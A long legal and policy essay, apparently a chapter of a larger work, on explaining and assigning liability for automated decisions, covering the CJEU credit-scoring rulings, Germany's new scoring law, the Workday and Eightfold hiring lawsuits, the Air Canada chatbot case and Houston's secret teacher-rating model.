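Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks treat the score. The Wiesbaden court made that finding. The CJEU did not investigate lenders itself or put a number on "almost all", so a court with evidence about a different lender could apply the same rule and reach the opposite result.

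### What the agency cannot know

The agency calculates the score before the lender acts on it. If it sends a score of 480 to both lenders, it has made an automated decision for the one that applies a cut-off but only supplied information to the other. The agency could therefore break the law because of a lender's cut-off that it was never told about.

This is a serious objection, but the agency could respond in two ways. It sells scores for this purpose, and could require its customers to state in their contracts whether they use a cut-off. It could also treat every score as a decision and explain more scores than it has to. The second option is simpler, but the agency still couldn't tell an applicant whether a higher score would have got them the loan.

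A bank could have an employee glance at each applicant's payslip and then claim that it does not draw strongly on the score. An applicant who wants an explanation from the agency would have to disprove this, even though the bank holds the evidence. Uber's drivers had a similar problem, but the company they were suing held the records.

The reasoning could also apply beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies because both often prepare decisions that somebody else makes. If that comparison is right, a company could be responsible for an automated decision about people it has never dealt with.

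### The ten-euro phone contract

The ruling in OQ's case established that an agency may owe an explanation, but not what the explanation must contain. The CJEU considered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court called CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it.

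CK had already won most of her arguments in Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company's explanation was not good enough. The company had told CK little more than that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so because it considered the explanation sufficient, although the company had added nothing to it since the ruling.

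The information CK did receive was also misleading. It showed that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court that heard her next challenge therefore asked whether she was entitled to enough information to check that the explanation was true.

It appointed an expert, who listed what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose:

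- the personal data it had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could then have seen whether the company had treated her like everyone else.

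### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision was made and why it had the result it did. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, even if the company's system is complicated. The court derived this standard from people's rights to contest an automated decision and express their point of view, which they cannot do properly without knowing the reasons for the decision.

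Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. An invented example shows why. Suppose an agency estimates the chance that a customer will pay as 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where

z = 2 − 0.8 × unpaid debts − 0.1 × recent credit enquiries + 0.04 × years since the first bank account.

For a customer with one unpaid debt, three recent enquiries and a two-year-old account, *z* is 0.98 and the estimated chance is 73 per cent, below the 80 per cent the phone company requires. The formula contains everything needed to work out why the customer fell short, but most customers could not do this.

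A letter that repeats the faults in CK's case would also fail:

> Your creditworthiness is insufficient. We calculate creditworthiness from socio-demographic data by a recognised statistical method, and give these data equal weight. The details are a trade secret.

The customer cannot tell from this letter which data the agency used or what to dispute. A better explanation would put the same calculation into words:

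> We told the phone company that there was a 73 per cent chance you would pay your bills. It requires at least 80 per cent. We based our estimate on how people with similar records have paid. We used three facts about you: one unpaid debt of €180 from June, three credit enquiries in the past year, and a first bank account opened two years ago. The unpaid debt lowered the estimate most. Without it, the estimate would have been 86 per cent. Without the three enquiries, it would have been 78 per cent, which is still too low. If you don't owe the debt, you can send us proof.

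The customer can see from this letter what to check. If the debt belongs to someone else, correcting the record would be enough to change the outcome, but disputing the enquiries would not. The CJEU suggested this approach when it said the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Inviting the customer to send proof goes further than the CJEU required, but it takes the agency little effort.

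The letter can mention the 80 per cent threshold only if the phone company has disclosed it. Otherwise, the agency could still explain how the debt affected the estimate, but it could not say that the debt was the reason the customer did not get the contract.

An expert could use the formula, but not the letter, to recalculate the score and find out whether the agency had made a mistake or treated a group of people unfairly. The customer has to trust the letter, and CK's experience shows that an explanation that is easy to understand can be wrong. The customer also can't tell from the letter whether one unpaid bill of €180 should count for so much.

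### Who weighs trade secrets

The CJEU partly addressed this problem by ruling that a company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

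The company can still keep some things secret, but it no longer decides alone which ones. The regulator or judge who sees the calculation can also check whether the explanation was true, which the applicant cannot do. But this protects only people who complain, and the official needs the expertise to understand the model. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert and still asked the CJEU for help.

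*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information. That was more than five and a half years after the Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. By then, anyone refused a phone contract will have found another or gone without. The standard is therefore more useful for improving the letters agencies send to everyone than for reversing any one refusal.

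### Germany changes its law

The German parliament has replaced the disputed section 31. In 2024, a government bill proposed a new section 37a on scoring in response to the CJEU's ruling, according to the Bundestag, but the rule that became law came in through an amendment to a consumer credit bill. The legal affairs committee backed the amended bill on 15 April 2026. The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, voted for it, and the AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) records these votes and gives 20 November 2026 as the date the rule takes effect. The full parliament passed the bill on 17 April, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026).

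Section 37a uses the exception for decisions that national law authorises. It allows automated scoring, so people can no longer argue that scoring is unlawful simply because it is automated. In return, the law restricts what goes into a score and gives people rights against those who create or use one. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), Germany's official gazette, bans the use of:

- especially sensitive data, such as health data
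- age, sex and name
- data from social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- address data.

The section applies when a company creates or uses a score for a decision about a contract, whether or not the lender draws strongly on the score. An agency therefore doesn't need to know a lender's cut-off to know that the rules apply. This answers much of the objection about what agencies cannot know, at least in Germany. But vzbv still asks whether the law reliably covers every external credit score.

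On request, an agency must tell people which of their data and which criteria it used, and how much weight the most influential criteria had. It must also tell them how informative the score is, what scores it calculated and who received them. Under a separate provision, a lender that refuses a consumer loan because of information from a credit database must promptly say so and disclose the information it received and the types of data it considered. If an ordinary consumer loan involves an automated credit check, the applicant can also have a person at the lender explain the check, listen to the applicant's view and review the decision.

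Together, these rules should give a refused borrower an explanation of the score from the agency and an explanation of its effect on the application from the lender. The law requires the lender to explain what the automated processing meant for the decision. It does not expressly require the lender to disclose its cut-off, but a lender that refuses everyone below 500 could hardly give an honest explanation without mentioning that number. CK would benefit less from these rules, since an ordinary phone contract is not a loan and the lender's duties would probably not apply.

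Bitkom (2026), an industry association for digital businesses, argued in February that the draft law would not create legal certainty, and criticised its complete ban on address data. The credit agency CRIF had already objected to an earlier draft in its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), because it considered parts of that draft contrary to EU law.

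The 2023 judgment gives this legal objection some support. The CJEU said that national laws authorising automated decisions cannot fix in advance the outcome of weighing a company's interests against a person's rights. A court might see a complete ban on address data as doing that. But the judgment also requires such laws to include safeguards against discrimination, and an address can reveal a lot about somebody's income or ethnic origin. If a court struck down the section, SCHUFA would again need another legal basis for its scores.

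### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American law gives applicants an explanation without treating the score as a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. The notice must state that the credit agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. SCHUFA told OQ much the same, but the statement does less harm in the American system because the lender has to supply the reasons. These duties apply whether a person or a machine made the decision, which avoids arguments about how strongly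 the lender relied on the score. However, a factor such as "too many recent enquiries" does not tell applicants how much it mattered or what would have changed the result. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duties remain because they come from the two statutes and the regulation.

### SCHUFA's new score

In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a consumer credit score that people can calculate themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). It runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. The score makes it harder to argue that a credit agency cannot reveal its weights without ruining its business, but it doesn't show whether adding up points predicts repayment as well as a secret model would.

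Adding up points also makes a score easy to question. If an applicant is 40 points short of a lender's cut-off, any criterion on which they lost 40 points or more was enough to cause the refusal. An applicant who knows the cut-off can identify these criteria and check the data behind them.

The change also removes one source of confusion. According to BIIA, a trade body for business information companies, the "basic score" that SCHUFA used to show consumers differed from the score it gave to businesses. People could therefore learn little from their own score about the one a bank had used. With the new score, consumers and companies see the same number.

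However, many companies still use the old scores. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about a quarter of the companies that bought its previous industry scores had switched, and only eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers to have switched by the end of 2026 and has given them until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval. Since the largest customers have been slower to switch, the new score may account for less than a quarter of credit checks. Until the change is complete, an applicant can receive a full and accurate explanation of a score that played no part in the refusal. CK had much the same problem when the information she received did not match the assessment that lost her the contract.

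Consumers have also complained about the new score. The consumer federation vzbv examined case descriptions from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, but scored only 695. Others asked why their rating had fallen, but received general information about the method. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't establish how common such problems are, but they show that publishing twelve criteria does not guarantee consumers an answer about their own score.

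Several complaints were about the criteria. People said they lost points for moving home or switching to cheaper providers, and a 22-year-old thought the score penalised him for being young. SCHUFA dealt with one such problem in its new score, which counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, according to PwC Legal. People who compare several offers therefore no longer lose points for each.

The new law may not settle the complaint about age. It bans age as an input, but the complaints mention the age of a person's oldest credit card, and a 22-year-old can't have had a card for 15 years. The complaints also suggest that the score depends partly on how long someone has lived at their address. If courts treat that as address data, SCHUFA will have to remove it.

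### What a person can change

Section 37a gives people the right to contest a decision that relies on a score, to express their view and to have a human decide. How useful this right is depends on which company that human works for. A SCHUFA employee who adds up the same twelve numbers will get the same total. They can correct a wrong entry, but if the data is right, they have nothing to reconsider unless SCHUFA lets them depart from its formula. According to vzbv, one consumer who asked for a review was told only that the score was correct and could not be changed. Another consumer wanted to correct how long he had lived at his address, but SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence.

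The man with €300,000 could show a loan officer at the bank his account statements, which the score is not allowed to include, and the officer could approve the loan without changing the score. The bank must also consider an applicant's income and expenses before it lends, so it cannot approve a loan on the score alone. It is less clear whether this rule would stop a bank from refusing people whose scores fall below a cut-off before it has looked at anything else.

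The loan officer may not use this freedom. The new legislation bars banks from linking the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to how many consumer loans they approve. This removes an incentive to lend too freely, but officers still have a reason to refuse applicants with low scores. An officer who approves such a loan may have to justify it if the borrower stops paying, while one who follows the score and refuses has no bad loan to justify.

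## Workday's applicant screening and the liability of the vendor

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of personnel and recruiting software, for discrimination. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, and says that all of them rejected him, but he did not sue the employers. Job applicants in the United States generally have no right to learn why an employer rejected them, and those who suspect the software of discrimination have to work out whom to sue. German law now gives refused borrowers rights against both the company that scores them and the lender that turns them down.

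The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* has since issued several rulings on whether a vendor can be liable for decisions that its customers formally make. By mid-November 2026 no court had found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

### From application to rejection

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises the process that Mobley alleges. He would find a vacancy on a site such as LinkedIn, click through to a Workday page on the employer's website, create an account and enter his work history. Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. Workday's tools then evaluated him and recommended that the employer accept or reject him.

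Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. His résumé showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age. He once applied to the insurer Unum at 12.55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1.50 a.m.

A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no person read the application, but not that AI rejected it. An employer might ask whether applicants hold a certain licence and set the software to reject everyone who answers no. Those rejections would arrive just as quickly without involving Workday's AI.

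The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes Workday's answers to the plaintiffs' questions about one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match. The tool compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers that buy Workday's recruiting product can turn it on or off. The lawsuit also covers two features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest for new openings.

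Most of the rest is disputed. The table draws on the two orders, the trade publication HR Dive (2026), and a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*.

| | The plaintiffs allege | Workday says |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections | The tools reject some applicants and recommend others | The tools cannot reject anyone without some action by the employer |
| Source of bias | Some algorithms learn from a company's existing staff and repeat past preferences | The tools look only at qualifications for the job |
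| Race, age and disability | The tools can infer them from details such as a college or a period of medical leave | The tools are not trained to use or identify them |
| Differences between employers | All the tools share a component that discriminates | Each employer decides which features to use |
| Extent of use | Applicants met the tools at a wide range of employers | Most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match |

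As in *Lokken*, the rulings so far have not tested whether the allegations are true.

### Workday's defence

Workday told The Spokesman-Review that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control of hiring (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*). In a November 2026 brief, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

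This is right as a description of formal authority. Workday cannot hire anybody or make an employer interview anybody. The employer writes the job posting, chooses the features and can interview an applicant whom the software graded "low". But a recruiter who has time to open only the applications graded "strong" has authority over the rest without exercising control over them.

The claims still in the case against Workday allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intends it to. Workday's assurance that its tools ignore race, age and disability would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but it doesn't rule out disparate impact. A tool that marks people down for gaps in employment disadvantages those who took a year off for cancer treatment, even if it has no data about their diagnoses.

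### The ruling of July 2024

US discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Mobley argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an "indirect employer" that interfered with his access to their jobs. Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory because such an agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She considered it plausible that Workday was an agent, so she didn't need to decide whether it was an indirect employer. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate.

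The agency argument that she accepted runs as follows:

1. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. A company is such an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform.
3. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance are functions of this kind.
4. Workday's customers delegated them to Workday through its tools.
5. Workday is therefore liable as an employer if it discriminates in performing them.

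Workday objected that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, without making the agents liable themselves. It relied on an earlier decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, that employees cannot sue individual supervisors under these laws. Lin held that Workday had raised the objection too late and that the objection was also wrong. The earlier decision protected individuals who had limited resources and whose employers could easily discipline them, and neither condition applies to Workday. Appeals courts elsewhere had held outside companies liable as agents, including a company that calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that favoured men. But the Ninth Circuit did not consider outside companies in its decision about supervisors, so Lin's ruling that agents can themselves be liable could still be overturned on appeal.

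Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing this. Workday's lawyer accepted that those employers could not have discriminated intentionally. Lin concluded that, without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

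This gap is narrowed by the rejected applicants' ability to bring a disparate-impact claim against the employers, since such a claim does not require showing that the employers knew about the filter. But the applicants would then be suing companies that neither built the filter nor knew about it, while the vendor that built it would be accountable only to the other parties to its contracts.

### What counts as delegation

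Most of the case depends on the fourth step, which is a question of fact. Lin gave two examples of software that does not make its vendor an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet, removes everyone over 40 and emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet company nor the email provider has taken part in the decision. On the facts Mobley alleges, Workday is different because its tools go beyond applying the employer's criteria and use AI to reject some applicants and recommend others.

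*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026), an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, defends the ruling and adds two more exclusions. A company that supplies a database of candidates without scoring them is not an agent. A developer that publishes an AI model for employers to install themselves is not an agent either, because it never agreed to act for any of them.

The hardest objection Chang considers is that employers may not control Workday's models. In common law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and subject to the principal's control. An employer that cannot see how the models reach their results, or watch them work, seems to have little control over them. On this argument, Workday would be an independent contractor and fall outside the statute.

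Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, which a principal can have without using it. Employers can reconfigure the features or switch them off, check the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Chang calls the arrangement "Functional Control Inversion", because the employer keeps the right to control the work but hands over the screening.

This is a persuasive answer to the objection, though some of the listed rights prove little, since customers can end a contract with almost any supplier, including the spreadsheet company. The answer also complicates Workday's defence, because the more the company insists that customers keep full control of hiring, the easier it is to show the control that an agency relationship requires. Workday can still deny that its customers delegated anything, but then it has to show that they really make the decisions themselves.

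Chang also argues that the theory can survive recent changes in federal law and policy. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts must defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination laws, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Three months later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. None of these changes removed the word "agent" from the statute, the word on which Lin's ruling relies, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue.

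California went further in October 2025. Its employment regulations now define an agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, even if an automated system does some or all of the work. Chang treats the agreement among Lin, the regulators and the plaintiffs' latest complaint as strong evidence that the theory is sound, because three independent drafters reached it. But they were not very independent, since the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling and the plaintiffs had every reason to match their complaint to it.

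### A tool that only ranks

Suppose 500 people apply for a job, half of them over 40. Software ranks the applications, and the recruiter has time to read the top 60. If 20 of those 60 come from people over 40, the recruiter reads 8 per cent of the older applicants' applications and 16 per cent of the younger applicants'. Nobody reads the other 440, so the ranking has the same effect on them as an automatic rejection, even though the vendor can truthfully say that its tool rejected nobody.

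The difference between 8 and 16 per cent would not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, since a defendant can try to show that a reasonable factor other than age explains it. But in a case against the vendor, a court would reach that question only if ranking counted as a delegated function.

Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never depart from its recommendations, but not if they weigh them as one input among several. This test is based on what happens in practice. However, as with the CJEU's test for credit scores, the same product could make Workday an agent of one employer and not of another, depending on recruiters' habits that Workday may not be able to observe.

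Another difficulty is that employers normally choose to delegate, but recruiters can start deferring to a ranking without their employer choosing this. Participants in the American résumé experiment deferred to the AI although nobody had told them to follow it. If an employer forbids its recruiters to rely on the grades alone and they do so anyway, it is unclear whether the employer has delegated the decision. Chang does not discuss this case.

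Lin has not settled the question for rankings, but the rule she set for joining the lawsuit is broader than Chang's test. Applicants can join if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically. They don't have to show that anyone followed the score.

### The 15,000 applicants

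On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age-discrimination collective action against Workday. They have to opt in to take part. She reasoned that whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants is a question they all share, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. Applicants needn't show that they would have got the job, because the injury they allege is having to compete on unequal terms.

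The only immediate effect of provisional approval is that potential members receive notice of the case. Chang overstates what Lin approved by describing the collective as "aggregating approximately 1.1 billion processed applications". The figure is Workday's count of all applications that employers rejected through its platform in the period, including those no AI had scored. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective.

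Their claims depend on a disputed reading of the age-discrimination law. Workday argued that the law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts in other regions have held the same. On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that it protects applicants too. She followed a 2017 decision by her own court and found the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's long-standing interpretation persuasive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the Ninth Circuit sides with Workday, the age claims will fail regardless of the statistical evidence.

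The March ruling also dismissed the claims under California's own discrimination law and plaintiff Jill Hughes's claim that the tools discriminated against her because of cancer and asthma. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing doubted that screening software could detect either condition from a job application. The plaintiffs then added an allegation that the tools pick up on medical leave and patterns in a work history that suggest treatment and recovery.

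That was enough for Lin to let Hughes's claim proceed on 22 June 2026, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood. She also restored the California claims, because the plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designs and operates its tools from its headquarters in the state. She struck out a new argument that Workday was liable as a direct employer because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs had added it without permission.

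The next dispute is over whether the applicants can sue as a group. In September they asked Lin to approve a class action on race, sex, age and disability, arguing that the case was too costly and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic, according to *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective as well. It argues that employers configure the software differently and make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. If the collective were broken up, its members could bring separate cases, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

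Workday has a reasonable point if the tools work differently for each employer, because a pattern at one company would then be weak evidence of a pattern at another. But most applicants could not pursue a case separately, because one person's rejections rarely show a statistical disparity and few people could pay an expert to analyse thousands of other applications. Lin plans to hold a hearing on the class action in March 2027.

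### Evidence that applicants cannot get

Lawsuits are supposed to give rejected applicants evidence they could never get alone, but this one has so far done so only in part. The plaintiffs asked for the data from Workday's tests of its products for bias, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on 29 May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The tests were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. Workday's public statements that it tests for bias did not change this.

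This confidentiality lets companies look for problems without creating evidence against themselves, which may encourage some to test more. It also lets Workday reassure customers by mentioning its tests without showing the results to the people who claim its tools harmed them.

The plaintiffs also wanted data about other applicants, which Workday stores for its customers. Beeler ruled that Workday does not legally control this data, because Workday has no right to obtain it from customers on demand. The plaintiffs had already sent formal demands to some of the customers, and several replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. But she ordered Workday to hand over the demographic reports it files with the government about its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools as its customers.

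### Who pays

Employers would still be liable if the vendor were. Lin cited a 1978 Supreme Court statement that an employer cannot avoid responsibility by delegating a discriminatory programme. In June 2026 she added that, under California law, Workday is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, so applicants don't first have to win against an employer. An applicant could therefore sue Workday, the employer or both.

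The companies can decide between themselves who bears the cost. Under an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. Chang says Workday already negotiates such clauses with its more than 10,000 customers, but Chang does not quote one, so it is unclear which party covers the other's losses and which losses are covered.

If the vendor indemnifies employers, the cost of a biased model falls on the company that can fix it. The vendor has less reason to look for faults when employers indemnify it instead, and employers then pay for faults in a model they cannot inspect. A cap on the vendor's indemnity can also leave employers with most of the loss. For example, if a vendor covers an employer's losses only up to one year's fees of $200,000, and the employer owes $5 million in damages, the employer must pay the remaining $4.8 million.

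Chang sees these contracts as the right way to handle the risk, and argues that staffing agencies have faced similar liability for decades and survived. The comparison is fair as far as the industry's survival goes, but a large vendor can present the same terms to thousands of customers, and a small employer may have little chance to change them. An indemnity also doesn't require anyone to give rejected applicants an explanation or reconsider their applications.

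### The right to see an applicant's profile

A second lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, deals more directly with what applicants can find out. Job applicants filed it against another vendor of hiring software in a California state court on 20 January 2026. They allege that Eightfold gathered information about them from unverified outside sources without their knowledge or consent, and used it to rank them by their "likelihood of success". The case was still under way in March 2026.

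The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. The federal act governs credit scores and also covers reports used for employment. Where it applies, people can ask the reporting company for their file and dispute mistakes in it. An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant may then be able to correct a wrong job title or a missing qualification while the vacancy is still open.

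None of this requires proof of discrimination or delegation. Chang suggests that the lawyers chose this law because Eightfold only makes recommendations to recruiters, which would make it harder to treat as an agent. That is plausible, but not having to prove a statistical disparity may have been reason enough.

The plaintiffs will have to show that Eightfold's profiles are consumer reports, as the act defines them. If Eightfold collected outside information about people and passed an assessment of them to employers, its work resembled a credit agency's. If it only processed what applicants had sent to the employer, it looks more like a software supplier. Even if the plaintiffs win completely, an applicant who corrects a date would get a more accurate profile, but no right to a different ranking method or to the job.

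### "A human decided" and "the system decided"

Air Canada tried the opposite of Workday's defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim that a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

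Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Mobley lacks that advantage, and job applicants usually don't see their scores.

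Such cases suggest that organisations describe their systems in whichever way reduces their liability. They point to a person where the law restricts automated decisions, as Uber did with its risk team in Kraków, but may point to the system where the law holds them to their own words or choices, as Air Canada did. If courts accept both arguments, an organisation can use software to save the cost of human judgment and still avoid responsibility for the result.

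The evidence that companies deliberately switch between accounts is weaker than the argument suggests. Uber and Air Canada were different companies facing different laws, and each gave one account in its own case. Workday comes closer to switching. Its website advertised that it could shorten hiring "by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", where "dispositioning" is recruiters' jargon for deciding the outcome of an application. In court, it denied that it recommends applicants or screens them out. Even these statements could both be true if the software automatically applies rules that the employer chose.

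Lin's ruling makes switching less useful, whether or not it is deliberate. The employer is liable for any discrimination if a recruiter made the decision, and Workday may be liable as well if the employer left the decision to Workday's tools. But applicants still have to find out which happened. Mobley, who sued only Workday, could lose if recruiters or the employers' own rules rejected him.

Employers could settle the matter by recording, for each rejection, which score the recruiter saw, whether anyone opened the application and which rule closed it. Some of this information already exists. Workday told Lin that it can see which customers have turned on its AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up the grade that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant.

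## Secret formulas in public decisions: Houston, Wisconsin and Spain

Constitutional rights and transparency laws mostly bind governments, so the rejected applicants in the Workday case could not use them to find out how the software had graded them. People have a better chance of learning how they were assessed when a public body makes the decision. Courts in Texas, Wisconsin and Spain have each had to decide how much protection those rights give when the formula is secret.

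The three courts reached different results. A federal judge in Houston let a software company keep its formula secret but doubted that a school district could dismiss teachers based on it. Wisconsin's highest court let judges keep using a secret risk score, as long as it came with warnings. Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of a program that checks who qualifies for cheaper electricity.

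### How Houston scored its teachers

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District judged teachers partly by how much their pupils' results in standardised tests had improved. A "value-added" model tries to estimate how much of that improvement is due to the teacher. Houston used one called EVAAS, which it licensed from the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) outlines how it worked:

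1. The software compared the average growth in a teacher's pupils' scores with the state average for the same grade or course.
2. It divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the difference is.
3. It sorted the result into one of five ratings, from "well above" (2 or more) to "well below" (less than −2).

If a teacher's pupils improve by 6 points on average and the state average is 10, the difference is −4. Dividing that by a standard error of 1.6 gives −2.5, or "well below". If she had taught fewer pupils and the standard error were 2.5, the same difference would give −1.6, which is only "below". SAS's real calculation had many more steps.

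A teacher could lose her job because of a low rating. In 2012 the district made poor value-added results a reason for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell far short of that goal, with only 20 to 25 per cent of them leaving in each of the three school years to 2014. But it also assessed principals on whether the district met the goal, so a principal, much like the case managers at naviHealth, had a reason not to keep a teacher with a low score even if he or she wanted to.

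### Why nobody could check a score

SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and did not disclose them to the teachers or the district. It sells this kind of scoring, including to Tennessee, and kept the equations secret because a competitor who had them could sell the same thing. The district's lawyers argued that the teachers' constitutional rights did not entitle them to put SAS out of business.

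As a result, the district could not recompute the scores it relied on. It did not audit them or hire anyone else to, and it conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

Having the formula would not have been enough either, because each score depended on other teachers' pupils. Suppose, for example, that the state has only four teachers, the standard error is always 1.6, and somebody has recorded the growth of teacher B's pupils as 10 points when it was really 6.

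| Teacher | Pupils' growth | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −2.5, well below | −1.9, below |
| B | 10, corrected to 6 | 0, no detectable difference | −1.9, below |
| C | 11 | 0.6, no detectable difference | 1.3, above |
| D | 13 | 1.9, above | 2.5, well above |

The correction lowers the average from 10 to 9, and all four ratings change. Teacher A is no longer rated ineffective, although nothing about her own pupils has changed. With thousands of teachers, one correction would move the average far less. But EVAAS scores had two decimal places, and a teacher at −2.01 got a different rating from one at −1.99.

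The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate one teacher's score alone. It would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. So a teacher who found a mistake in her data could not get it corrected promptly, and the mistake could also make other teachers' scores wrong even if their own data was correct.

### The due-process claim and the settlement

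The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law, and most of Houston's teachers had a property right in their jobs, at least until their contracts ran out. In that region, a public school must explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Texas law also gave the teacher a hearing, where she could have a representative and cross-examine witnesses.

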